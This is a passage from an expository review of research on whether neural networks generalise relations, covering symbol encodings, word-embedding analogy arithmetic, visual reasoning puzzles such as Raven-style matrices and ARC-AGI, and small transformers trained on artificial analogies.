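Networks can fail on new symbols even when training has used every input unit, so units that stay off during training can't be the only reason one-hot codes fail. Brugiapaglia and colleagues gave 26 letters random vectors that used all the input units but were at right angles to one another. Networks trained without Y and Z still could not tell YY from YZ. When each letter instead had three active units out of 26, so that some letters overlapped, the networks partly succeeded.

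| Network | Code | Overlap between new and old symbols | Result with new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | One-hot | None | Fails |
| Fully connected | Random vectors at right angles | None | Fails |
| Fully connected | Three active units per letter | Some | Partly succeeds |
| Fully connected, rich training | Independent random vectors | Some | Succeeds with few training symbols |
| Weights shared between symbols | One-hot | None | Succeeds |
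| Transformer | Random embeddings | Very little | Labels correctly with enough variety, but copies poorly |

The overlap can be small. Five training vectors with 64 entries each cover five of the 64 dimensions, so on average a new vector has about 8% of its squared length in those five. This seems to be enough for the rich network, probably because its learned weights compare the two vectors along the dimensions that training covered. Its accuracy doesn't depend on d because, without constant terms in the network, shrinking both vectors by the same factor doesn't change the sign of the output.

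But it also means that the network has not learned to compare vectors in every direction. Given a new vector C, we can form a vector C* by keeping the part of C in the five covered dimensions and reversing the rest. C* is very different from C, but if the network learned by ordinary gradient descent, the theorem of Brugiapaglia and colleagues implies that it gives the pair of C and C* the same rating, on average, as two copies of C. A test with randomly chosen symbols would almost never include such a pair.

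## Does word-vector arithmetic find relations or near neighbours?

If the step from "man" to "woman" in a word-embedding space matches the step from "king" to "queen", adding that step to "king" can complete the analogy. But "queen" is also one of the words closest to "king", so the arithmetic may return the correct answer mainly because the two words are close.

### The parallelogram model

The idea is older than word embeddings. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, treated each concept as a point in a space where similar concepts lie close together. In "A is to B as C is to what?", the ideal answer lies at

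I = C + B − A

and people are more likely to choose an option the closer it is to I. The points A, B, I and C form a parallelogram.

To test this, Rumelhart and Abrahamson used a space that Nancy Henley had derived from people's ratings of how different 30 mammals were from one another. It had three dimensions, one of them size. Thirty-five students then ranked four options for each of 30 problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" They ranked the option closest to the ideal point first 70.9% of the time, and the most distant one first 4.6% of the time. Henley's raters had compared animals only in pairs, so ordinary similarity judgements were enough to produce a space that predicted analogies.

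### King, man and woman

Forty years later, researchers found the same pattern in embeddings learned from text. Word2vec trains a small network to predict which words occur near a given word. Each input word has a one-hot code, and the weights from its input unit become its embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described how King − Man + Woman gives a vector closest to Queen's, and built a large test set of such problems.

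Here is a version with two dimensions, royalty and femaleness. Let man be (1, 1), woman (1, 3), king (5, 1) and queen (5, 3). Then

king − man + woman = (5 − 1 + 1, 1 − 1 + 3) = (5, 3)

which is exactly queen. Now suppose that woman is at (1, 1.5) instead. The sum is (5, 1.5), which is 0.5 from king but 1.5 from queen, so the nearest word is "king" itself. Programs usually avoid this answer by excluding the three words in the question. "Queen" then wins if no other word is nearby. It would also win if we subtracted the step from man to woman instead of adding it, which would take us to (5, 0.5). In that case, the answer is right only because "queen" is the nearest word left.

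### A sum of similarities

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, rewrote the search in a way that makes this problem easier to see. If every embedding has length 1, the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. Searching for the word x closest in direction to C − A + B then means finding the highest value of

x · (C − A + B) = x · C − x · A + x · B

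Finding the word closest to "king" − "man" + "woman" amounts to finding a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man". This shows that one large similarity can decide the answer. It doesn't prove that embeddings lack relations, because both descriptions are of the same calculation.

For example, Levy and Goldberg asked "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" and got Mosul, another Iraqi city:

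| | Mosul | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Baghdad | 0.244 | 0.206 |
| Plus similarity to England | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| Minus similarity to London | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Score | 0.244 | 0.217 |

For the analogy "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", adding and subtracting word vectors gives Mosul instead of Iraq. Iraq is more similar to England, since both are countries, but Mosul's similarity to Baghdad outweighs this. This result comes from vectors based directly on counts of neighbouring words, and word2vec made the same mistake. Levy and Goldberg fixed it by multiplying each candidate's similarities to England and Baghdad and dividing by its similarity to London. On the test set of Mikolov and co-workers, this method raised the accuracy of word2vec embeddings from 62.7% to 66.7%, and that of the count vectors from 45.1% to 68.2%. Since the count vectors did as well without a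 neural network, the regularities must already be in the word counts.

Levy and Goldberg also tried using only the direction of the step, choosing the word x for which x − C pointed most nearly the same way as B − A, however far x was from C. Accuracy with word2vec fell to 14.5%. Starting from "king", this method tends to find female things that need not be royal. On a different test, which only required ranking word pairs that were already closely related, it scored 44.8%, against 38.5% for the usual sum. Direction can thus help to choose among plausible answers, but nearness narrows a whole vocabulary down to them.

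### Linzen's controls

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how much nearness could achieve by itself. The controls used the same test set but left out part of the question or reversed the step:

| Method | Result in one word2vec space |
|---|---|
| Full sum, question words excluded | 60% correct on average |
| Closest word to B and C, ignoring A | About 31% on average |
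| Closest word to C, ignoring A and B | About 24% on average; 70% for plurals |
| Step taken in the opposite direction | 45% for plurals |
| Full sum, question words allowed | C was the closest word in 93% of cases, and B in 5% |

A correct plural is weak evidence of a consistent offset, because "bananas" is usually close to "banana" anyway. But the full sum beat all the controls in every category, so the offset contributes something. The full sum's lead over the nearest neighbour of C was largest (42 percentage points) in the space trained with only two context words on each side, even though that space had the lowest total score of the three tested.

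We can work out why the method so rarely succeeds when it may return the question words. With embeddings of length 1, "queen" beats "king" only if

(queen − king) · (woman − man) > ½ |queen − king|²

If the two offsets are equally long, their cosine similarity must be above 0.5 (an angle of less than 60 degrees). Most offsets in these embeddings are evidently not that similar. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) reached a similar conclusion by splitting the score into parts, but noted that embeddings with weak offsets may still contain regularities.

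Reversing the problems gave further evidence that nearness matters. The step from Chicago to Illinois is the same as the step back with its sign changed, so a test of offsets should be equally hard in both directions. But accuracy fell from 69% for finding a US city's state to 17% for finding a city in a given state. That may be because several cities share a state, but accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, where each country has one answer. Across categories, these changes correlated with changes in how often the nearest neighbour of C was correct (r = 0.72). *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* adds that the method gets worse as the related words become less similar, which is where analogy ought to be most useful.

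### Why word counts produce parallel offsets

Word2vec is never trained on analogies. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain the parallel offsets between analogous word pairs by assuming that each word has a list of attributes and that each attribute affects the word's contexts independently.

Take the ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance. Suppose that being royal multiplies a word's ratio with "throne" by 8 and with "dress" by 2, while being female multiplies only the ratio with "dress", by 4:

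| Word | Ratio with "throne" | Ratio with "dress" | Base-2 logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, −1 |
| woman | 0.5 | 2 | −1, 1 |
| king | 4 | 1 | 2, 0 |
| queen | 4 | 4 | 2, 2 |

With the raw ratios, king − man + woman gives (4, 2.5), which is not queen, but with their logarithms it gives (2, 2), which is queen. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each attribute contributes a fixed offset. Word2vec's training error would be lowest if its dot products matched logarithms of this kind, but it has too few dimensions to match them all.

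Korchinski and co-workers proved that the parallelograms are exact if attributes are independent and the embeddings use logarithms of co-occurrence ratios. In counts from Wikipedia, logarithms also gave better results than raw ratios. The theory explains an earlier finding that analogies still work after researchers delete every direct co-occurrence of the related words, such as "king" with "queen". In the Wikipedia data, these deletions barely reduced accuracy. The embedding of "king" reflects how the word occurs with thousands of others, so removing a few pairs hardly changes it. The model leaves out complications such as words with several meanings.

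*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) showed that a close approximation of word2vec learns one direction at a time, beginning with the strongest patterns in the counts. On Wikipedia, the strongest patterns were broad topics. The network also learns more abstract directions that can complete analogies, even though training doesn't reward it for keeping offsets parallel.

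The theory matters for Blank's question because its attributes, such as being royal or female, are features, meaning properties of a single item. The step from "man" to "woman" changes one feature, and the answer to the analogy is a new combination of familiar features. This step is much like the fixed vector T that Leech and colleagues used for cutting, except that the network learned the features from text.

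### When offsets are not parallel

Attributes are rarely independent. "Queen" has uses in chess and beekeeping that we couldn't predict from royalty and femaleness. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculated how such interactions limit parallelism in a simplified network whose items vary in shape and colour. Let ν be the strength of the interaction between shape and colour divided by the strength of shape alone, with νₓ for the inputs and νᵧ for the correct outputs. At the end of training, the cosine similarity between the step from circle to square in red and the same step in blue is

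(1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

The steps become perfectly parallel if either the inputs or the outputs have no interaction. The similarity is 0.6 if both ratios are 0.25, but only 0.33 if both are 0.5, which would be too low for "queen" to rank above "king" with offsets of equal length. The formula applies to a network with two linear layers, but Yang and colleagues also found a deep image network whose steps never became nearly parallel.

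Some perfectly regular relations don't produce a constant offset. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two month names appear together depends on the interval between the months. They proved that this pattern arranges the months in a circle, and found such circles in both word embeddings and large language models.

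If the months are evenly spaced on a circle, 30 degrees apart, the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August. Adding the January-to-February step to July gives a point closest to June. A rotation of 30 degrees would give the right answer for every month, so the embeddings contain the relation "next month", but addition is the wrong way to apply it. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries, which explain why language models represent objects in the night sky on a sphere.

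### Do people complete parallelograms?

Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, collected about 30 of people's own completions for each of hundreds of word analogies. They compared the parallelogram rule with one that ranks words by their similarity to C. When the two rules ranked a response differently, the similarity rule ranked it higher in 54% of cases with word2vec embeddings and 57% with GloVe embeddings. The parallelogram rule was relatively good at predicting the most common response but did worse on the rest.

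Even problems that connect distant subjects may not distinguish between the two rules. In "answer is to riddle as key is to what?", the source and target have little in common, but "lock" is closely associated with "key".

Peterson and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were. They compared these ratings with the cosine similarity of the pairs' offsets, where an offset is the difference between the vectors of the two words in a pair. Cosine similarity predicted the ratings well for some relations, such as the one between "farmer" and "tractor", but failed completely for contrasts such as "old" and "young" or "buy" and "sell". Costello's objection to Leech and co-workers' model suggests a reason. The relation "reverse of" holds in both directions, but a fixed offset that leads from "old" to "young" can't also lead from "young" to "old".

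### The 2026 comparison with language models

In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the parallelogram had failed because it is a bad model or because people often produce poor analogies. They had six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, each answer 846 of the same problems 40 times, giving 203,040 responses. They also recruited 390 people to rate how similar the two relations were in 4,048 completed analogies from people and models.

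Raters scored answers from five of the six models above people's, but the largest difference was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", models produced "shock", which scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. The models' advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers to each problem. People had given a wider range of answers, including more weak ones.

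The researchers then tested how well three rules predicted the answers, using GloVe embeddings. The third rule starts by checking whether A is closer to B or to C. It then looks for a word near C in the first case and near B in the second. The table gives the share of answers that each rule ranked in the top 0.1% of the vocabulary, or about 2,200 words:

| Rule | People's answers | Models' answers |
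|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram | 78% | 86% |
| Similarity to C | 84% | 89% |
| Near C or near B | 80% | 85% |

Similarity to C was again the best rule by this measure, for both people and models. The parallelogram did better at the top of the ranking, until similarity to C overtook it after the first 33 words for people and the first 80 for models.

The ratings gave clearer support for the parallelogram. Models had a larger advantage over people on problems where the offsets of the models' answers were more nearly parallel (standardised coefficient 0.21), and a slightly smaller one where the models' answers were closer to C than people's were (−0.10). Nearness to C thus helps predict which answers people and models give, but doesn't explain which ones people consider good.

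Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes what makes a word analogy good, even if neither people nor models produce analogies that way. Part of their evidence about how models produce analogies comes from the internal vectors of four models, where parallelism predicted the ratings much less well (coefficients from 0.03 to 0.09) than it did in GloVe (0.19). This makes it unlikely that the models simply add the vectors of whole words, but it doesn't rule out other geometric methods.

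The evidence supports the first part, but only modestly. Liu and colleagues trained the GloVe embeddings further on 123,454 analogies, which raised the share of the parallelogram method's top predictions that matched a person's answer from 4.8% to 9.8%. The correlation between its predictions and the ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24, which still accounts for less than 6% of the variation in ratings. Because this training used solved analogies, the improved results don't show what word counts can provide by themselves.

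### What an offset shows

An offset is good evidence that embeddings encode a relation if it is nearly parallel across many word pairs and leads to answers that nearness alone would miss. Adjective-to-superlative offsets meet the second condition better than plural offsets do, since Linzen's controls did poorly on superlatives. The lack of a constant offset is weaker evidence that a relation is absent, because a relation such as "next month" can be present without one. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a related alignment of embeddings inside transformers that learn analogies.

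Addition works on any vector, so it is a rule in Marcus's sense, and we can apply it to a word that never appeared in an analogy. But it gives a sensible answer only if the word's embedding already encodes the relevant features, which word2vec has to learn from the word's contexts. If a word never occurred in the training text and we added the vector from "man" to "woman" to its random starting vector, we would have no reason to expect the result to be close to the vector for its female counterpart.

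## Do networks trained on visual puzzles carry relations beyond their training range?

Researchers who generate visual puzzles by computer can choose exactly which shades, sizes and combinations a network is trained on. They can then test whether the network can apply a relation to values outside the training range.

### Matrix puzzles

In 1936 the psychologist John Raven introduced Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of pictures. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid with the bottom-right panel missing, and the solver has to pick the panel that completes it, typically from eight candidates. In an easy puzzle, the first row might contain one, two and three triangles, and the second row two, three and four. If the third row begins with four and five triangles, the answer is the panel with six.

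Raven designed each puzzle by hand, but a network needs far more of them than anyone could draw. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, therefore described a program that generates them, and they called the resulting collection Procedurally Generated Matrices. Each puzzle combines one to four triples, where a triple consists of a relation, a kind of object (shapes or lines) and an attribute, such as "progression, shape, colour". There are five relations:

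- **Progression:** the value rises along the row or column.
- **AND, OR and XOR:** the third panel contains whatever appears in both of the first two panels, in at least one of them, or in exactly one.
- **Consistent union:** the three panels draw on the same set of values, such as square, circle and triangle, in any order.

Attributes that no relation uses may vary at random to distract the solver.

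The collection has eight versions, called splits, each with 1.2 million training puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles. In the neutral split, the test puzzles are new but of the same kind as the training puzzles. Two other splits restrict colour and size, which have ten possible values each. In the interpolation split, the network trains on every second value and is tested on the ones in between. In the extrapolation split, it trains on the lower half of the values and is tested on the upper half. Every test puzzle in these two splits includes a relation on colour or size, so the network can't avoid the new values. "Interpolation" and "extrapolation" here refer to the range of a single feature, not to the convex hull of the images.

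### The first scores

The best network of 2018 was the Wild Relation Network, which turns each panel into a vector. It puts each of the eight candidates in the gap in turn, processes every pair of the nine panels in the same way, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. It then chooses the candidate with the highest score.

The table gives this network's accuracy on new puzzles of the same kind as its training puzzles and on the test puzzles. The last column gives the best test score among seven later networks compared in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025). Random guessing scores 12.5%.

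| Split | What is new in the test | 2018: like training | 2018: test | Best later test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the puzzles | 63.0 | 62.6 | 99.1 |
| Interpolation | Colours and sizes between familiar ones | 79.0 | 64.4 | 91.6 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | Pairs of attributes | 46.7 | 27.2 | 93.7 |
| Held-out triple pairs | Pairs of triples | 63.9 | 41.9 | 97.7 |
| Held-out triples | Seven of the 29 triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 48.8 |
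| Held-out line type | Any relation on the type of line | 59.5 | 14.4 | 30.1 |
| Held-out shape colour | Any relation on the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| Extrapolation | Colours and sizes beyond familiar ones | 69.3 | 17.2 | 39.3 |

The 2018 network solved 69.3% of the extrapolation puzzles within its training range and 17.2% outside it. The second score is lower than the 22.4% that another network achieved on the neutral split when it was given the eight candidates but not the grid.

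Barrett and colleagues suspected that the network might fail to perceive colours and sizes outside its training range, since the relations in the test were the same as in training. That can't explain the result for shape colour, because training didn't restrict the shades of the shapes. In that case, no relation in training involved shape colour, which encouraged the network to ignore it, but the test depended on it. Marcus's networks that were trained without odd numbers had failed for a similar reason.

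A further experiment suggests that learning the relations better would not have been enough for the network to extrapolate. When it also had to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle, its neutral score rose from 62.6% to 76.9%, and its score on held-out attribute pairs nearly doubled to 51.7%. In the extrapolation split, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 93.6% within the training range but fell from 17.2% to 15.5% outside it.

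Barrett and co-workers gave no formal human score for comparison. In informal tests, people with a lot of practice got over 80% right, but many newcomers failed every puzzle. The researchers thought that someone who could apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. They also allowed that the same person might not know what XOR means for size, so the correct way to extend a relation isn't always obvious.

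### Later networks

Later networks have nearly solved the neutral split and the two splits that recombine familiar triples or attributes, but they still struggle with new ranges and newly relevant attributes. DRNet has the best neutral score in the table but gets only 22.2% on extrapolation. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes models that are close to perfect on familiar puzzles but fall to near chance on extrapolation and held-out attributes.

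The 39.3% comes from a network described by Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024), in *Slot Abstractors*. It adapts the relational bottleneck to crowded scenes in two stages:

1. An object finder divides each panel into "slots", each of which should capture one object. The network keeps an object's features separate from its position.
2. Several attention heads compare the objects by taking dot products of their features. These comparisons control how information about positions moves between slots, but the features themselves go no further.

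Several heads let the network make several comparisons at once, for example one for colour and one for shape. This design had the best interpolation score, 91.6%, although some other networks scored higher than its 91.5% in the neutral condition.

The extrapolation result is harder to interpret because part of the network had already been trained on images with the values that the extrapolation split withholds. Before training the network on the puzzles, Mondal and colleagues trained its object finder to reconstruct images from the neutral split, which contains the full range of colours and sizes. If the 2018 failure was partly one of perception, this training should have helped, but with a score of 39.3%, it was far from enough. Mondal and colleagues trained only one network for each split, so we don't know how much the score varies between runs.

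Małkiński and Mańdziuk's network, PoNG, scored only 19.9% on extrapolation, even though it includes a type of normalisation that can make rows with different shades match. If we number the shades from 1 to 10, a row with shades 1, 2 and 3 has an average of 2, and a row with shades 6, 7 and 8 has an average of 7. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread turns both rows into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This probably didn't help PoNG much because the network normalises its internal code for the panels, not the shades themselves. The two rows come out alike only if that code keeps rising evenly beyond the shades in training, and nothing in training ensures that it will.

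### Wrong answers that force a comparison

Hill and co-workers changed the wrong answer choices instead of the network. Their puzzles have a source row of three panels and a target row of two, with four candidates for the missing panel. The source row might show a relation in the number of shapes, and the missing panel must complete the same relation in the colour of lines.

For example, suppose the first target panel contains a circle and a square, and the second contains a square and a triangle. A panel with only a square completes the row by AND, one with all three shapes completes it by OR, and one with a circle and a triangle completes it by XOR. If these are among the candidates, each is a sensible answer, and you need the source to tell which is right.

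As the source-hiding test described earlier showed, a network can learn to do without the source when the wrong answers are random. Hill and colleagues found that relational lures in training also improved transfer. These are the scores on test puzzles with lures, where guessing gives 25%:

| What is new in the test | Trained with random wrong answers | Trained with relational lures |
|---|---|---|
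| The pairing of two familiar domains | 58% | 83% |
| The target domain | About 60% | About 80% |
| Values beyond the training range | 43% | 62% (half-and-half mix of lures and random answers) |

For the last row, the researchers interleaved puzzles of both kinds in training. The lures helped all four network designs the researchers compared. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of puzzle, the Wild Relation Network's score on new pairings rose from 72% to 95%.

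Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that more recent networks get up to 98% on new pairings and 74% on values beyond the training range. The 74% is much higher than the best extrapolation score on the matrices, but these puzzles have four candidate answers instead of eight and only one relation each. The results are good evidence that a network can apply a familiar relation to a pairing it never trained on, but weaker evidence about new domains, because those can share features with familiar ones.

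The choice of wrong answers affects scores just as much with photographs. In one collection of photo analogies, also with four candidates, a network never trained on analogies scored 86.0% when the wrong answers were random but 50.3% when they were difficult. PoNG, which was trained on analogies, fell from 91.8% to 69.5%.

### Repairing RAVEN

The RAVEN puzzles were meant to be more varied than the 2018 matrices. Mitchell notes that the Wild Relation Network scored only 15% on them, against about 84% for college students. Later high scores were hard to interpret because a network could solve the puzzles from the answer choices alone. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) reports that some networks did even better without the grid than with it.

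Two groups kept the grids and replaced the answers:

- **Impartial-RAVEN** picks three attributes and one wrong value for each, then uses all eight combinations. If the choices are large or small, black or white, and pentagon or triangle, then each value appears in exactly four answers, and a majority vote is useless.
- **RAVEN-FAIR** starts with the right answer. It repeatedly picks an answer already in the set, changes one attribute and adds the result, until there are eight.

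Networks that saw only the answers scored below 20% with either version. RAVEN-FAIR's answer sets still hint slightly at the right answer. It is in the set from the start, so there are more chances to make variants of it than of any other answer. On average, it is directly linked to about 2.6 other answers, compared with 1.75 for an average member of the set. A network trained on many puzzles could learn to favour the answer with the most direct links.

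Several networks have since scored above 95% on Impartial-RAVEN, so networks can do well without the shortcut. But those puzzles use the same rules and attributes in training and testing. In *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024) made a harder version in which one attribute, such as colour, stays constant along every row during training. In the test, that attribute follows one of the other rules, which appeared in training only with other attributes.

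PoNG, which scores 95.9% on Impartial-RAVEN, gets 80.3% when the held-out attribute is colour and 59.4% when it is the type of shape. These scores should be compared with a baseline well above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight answers. In a puzzle with one group of shapes, the eight answers differ in only three attributes. A network that handled the other attributes perfectly but ignored the held-out one would be left with two answers at worst, so it would be right at least half the time, and roughly two thirds of the time if the three attributes are chosen at random. A network could therefore reach the shape-type score without carrying any rule over to the new attribute, and the colour score is only modest evidence that PoNG does so. With two attributes held out, PoNG's scores fall to between 32% and 45%.

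### Same or different in pictures

Judging whether two shapes are the same is a simpler test because it involves only one relation, but it is still surprisingly hard for standard image networks. The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test has 23 two-choice tasks, some about sameness and others about spatial relations. Mondal and colleagues report that after 1,000 training examples per task, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reached 94.9% on the spatial tasks but only 56.9% on the sameness tasks. Their own network reached 97.3% on the spatial tasks and 91.9% on the sameness tasks.

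One likely reason for the gap is that two matching shapes can look like anything. A filter can learn to detect a particular shape, but to recognize "same" the network has to compare the shapes with each other.

Mondal and colleagues also returned to the four tasks on which Webb and co-workers had tested their binding network. Training again used five of 100 characters and the test used the other 95, but this time several characters appeared in one image, in slightly shifted positions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

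| Network | Same or different | Matching pairs | Missing character | Pattern completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.6 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| Binding network with object finder | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.6 | 50.3 |
| Transformer with object finder | 68.5 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| Slot Abstractor | 96.4 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 |
| Slot Abstractor with ordinary attention | 80.0 | 58.2 | 43.9 | 60.0 |
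| Chance | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The binding network, which had been nearly perfect with one character per image, fell to chance on three tasks. This may be because it processes items in sequence, while the object finder outputs them in no fixed order. The last two networks differ only in whether object features can pass through the attention layers. Letting them through lowered accuracy by 16 to 51 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the bottleneck, and not just the object finder, contributed to the success.

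In a test with three-dimensional shapes, the training and test objects shared even fewer features. The network was trained on small and medium rubber cubes in four colours, then tested on large metal spheres and cylinders in four other colours. It scored 96.3% on matching pairs and 91.6% on pattern completion. So a network can recognise sameness in objects whose features are very different from those in its training puzzles, although its object finder had already been trained on images. These tasks only require the network to judge whether things match, whereas extending a progression to new sizes also requires it to represent how much two sizes differ.

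### Solving puzzles without training

Barak and Loewenstein (2024), in *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, used networks with no prior training. Each of their puzzles shows five images in which one feature (colour, number or size) increases by equal steps, while other features stay constant or vary at random. The solver chooses the sixth image from four candidates.

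The network starts with random weights for every puzzle. An encoder turns each image x into a single number, Z(x), and a second component scores each pair of neighbouring images:

R = (Z(next image) − Z(current image) + θ)²

R is zero if Z changes by exactly −θ from one image to the next. The network adjusts its weights ten times to reduce R for the five given images, then chooses the candidate sixth image with the lowest R. Averaged over all conditions, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and it was close to perfect on some puzzles without random features.

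A simplified encoder with one layer of weights, which start near zero, shows how this works. At the first adjustment, each weight changes in proportion to the average step, from one image to the next, in the activity of the unit it comes from. A unit with activities 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 over the five images has steps that are all 1, so its weight changes. A unit with activities 3, 5, 1, 4 and 3 has steps of 2, −4, 3 and −1, which average zero, so its weight stays the same. The encoder therefore comes to depend on units whose activity changes steadily.

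Barak and Loewenstein found the same pattern in the full network. Its first layers, which process the image, provide a random assortment of features, and the later layers amplify those that change with the order of the images. Freezing the first layers at their random values did not significantly change accuracy (57%), but freezing the later ones reduced it to 34%. The method also amplifies irrelevant features that happen to rise or fall along the sequence, which helps explain why random variation makes the puzzles harder.

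The network extrapolates in the sense that the right answer continues the series, so its value lies beyond those in the five images. It can't be recalling similar puzzles, because it wasn't trained on any. But it doesn't discover the relation, because the formula for R already specifies that something should change by equal steps. The network only has to find a feature that does. A trained network that completes progressions may likewise need little more than a feature that changes steadily and a bias toward steady change.

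### ARC-AGI

The puzzles described so far use a fixed list of relations, while François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use new rules. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to another grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts the solver in simple games without stating the rules or the goal.

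Large models now do very well on the grid puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning system in this year's competition scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In this system, several copies of a language model each write and test programs that might perform the transformation. A later stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

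With this method, the network has to find the right program, and running the program does the extrapolation. A program that makes every shape one step larger works for any size, including sizes absent from the examples, because it contains a variable in Marcus's sense. A high score is therefore strong evidence that the whole system can infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to new items. It is weaker evidence that the network could apply the rule without writing it down. These tasks also don't necessarily require a relation unlike any in training, because a new rule may be a new combination of familiar ideas, such as counting, copying and symmetry.

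In ARC-AGI-3 games, Frieder's system tries short series of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% without training any weights on the test games, so what it learns about a new game is in its notes and current context.

Memory has a large effect on these scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% for that model in the standard set-up, where it can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. An EconoTimes news report (2026) gives 99.9% for the same model with an adapter for its provider's own system, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% with such an adapter.

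OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that one setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning and the other compressed its history. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. A model that fails such a game may have worked out the rule and then lost track of it.

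## How do transformers learn analogies in controlled experiments?

Large language models train on so much text that it is hard to tell which relations are new to them. In 2026, two groups avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial facts. In both studies, entities began with unrelated representations and developed related ones because of the facts they appeared in.

### Two sets with one pattern of relations

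In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Gouki Minegishi and co-workers use two sets of entities that have the same pattern of relations. Suppose one set is a captain, a sailor and their ship, and the other is a headteacher, a teacher and their school. The network learns to complete three kinds of fact:

| Kind of fact | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single relation | captain, leads | sailor |
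| Single relation | headteacher, leads | teacher |
| Two relations combined | captain, leads, works in | ship |
| Counterpart (training) | captain, f | headteacher |
| Counterpart (test) | sailor, f | teacher |

The symbol f stands for "counterpart of". The words are only for our convenience, since the network receives every entity and relation as an arbitrary token. The two sets have the same relation tokens but no entities in common.

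By default, there are two sets of ten entities. Every ordered pair within a set has a relation, which makes 90 single-relation facts per set. The labels come at random from a list of 10,000. The transformer has one layer, one attention head and 128-dimensional embeddings. Training leaves out 10% of the combined facts and 10% of the counterparts.

Each default run tests only one analogy, because the test share is 10% of ten counterparts. The reported results average three runs. The network can't find the answer by elimination, because "teacher" is never the right answer after f in training, which lowers its score there. A larger, more convincing version divides 100 entities into two, four or five sets, leaving five to eight counterparts for the test if the share is still 10%. The networks learned the analogies in all three arrangements.

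The network acquired its abilities in a fixed order. It first memorised its training facts, then combined relations correctly in new cases, and then completed analogies by naming the missing counterparts. Adding entities delayed analogy much more than it delayed combining relations.

### When analogy fails to appear

Analogy was also much more fragile:

| Change to the default | Effect on analogy |
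|---|---|
| 100 relation labels | Never appears |
| 1,000 relation labels | Appears, then fades with further training |
| 90% of counterparts left out | Never appears |
| Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 | Appears earlier |
| Weight decay of 1 | Never appears |
| Many single-relation facts removed | Fails |
| Some labels in the second set replaced at random | Gets worse as more labels change |
| Embeddings of 64 numbers | Almost never appears |
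| Embeddings of 512 numbers | Harder to learn than with 128 or 256 |
| More layers | Often fails, but a better learning rate fixes this |

The network could still combine relations when weight decay was strong or many facts were missing. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that analogy depends on something other than memory or the general pressure towards small weights.

The two rows about missing and altered relations are the best evidence that the network uses relations. Removing or altering relations leaves the solved counterparts unchanged, so performance would not have dropped if the network had learned only from those counterparts.

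The number of labels suggests that the network uses a relation label much like a feature that only two counterparts share. With 10,000 labels and ten entities per set, the chance that a label starting from one entity also starts from another in the same set is below 1%. "Leads" would therefore link the captain to the sailor, the headteacher to the teacher, and almost certainly no one else. The sailor and the teacher would be the only two answers to any question about "leads", and they would share nine such labels. With 100 labels, the chance of a repeat rises to 57%, and analogy fails.

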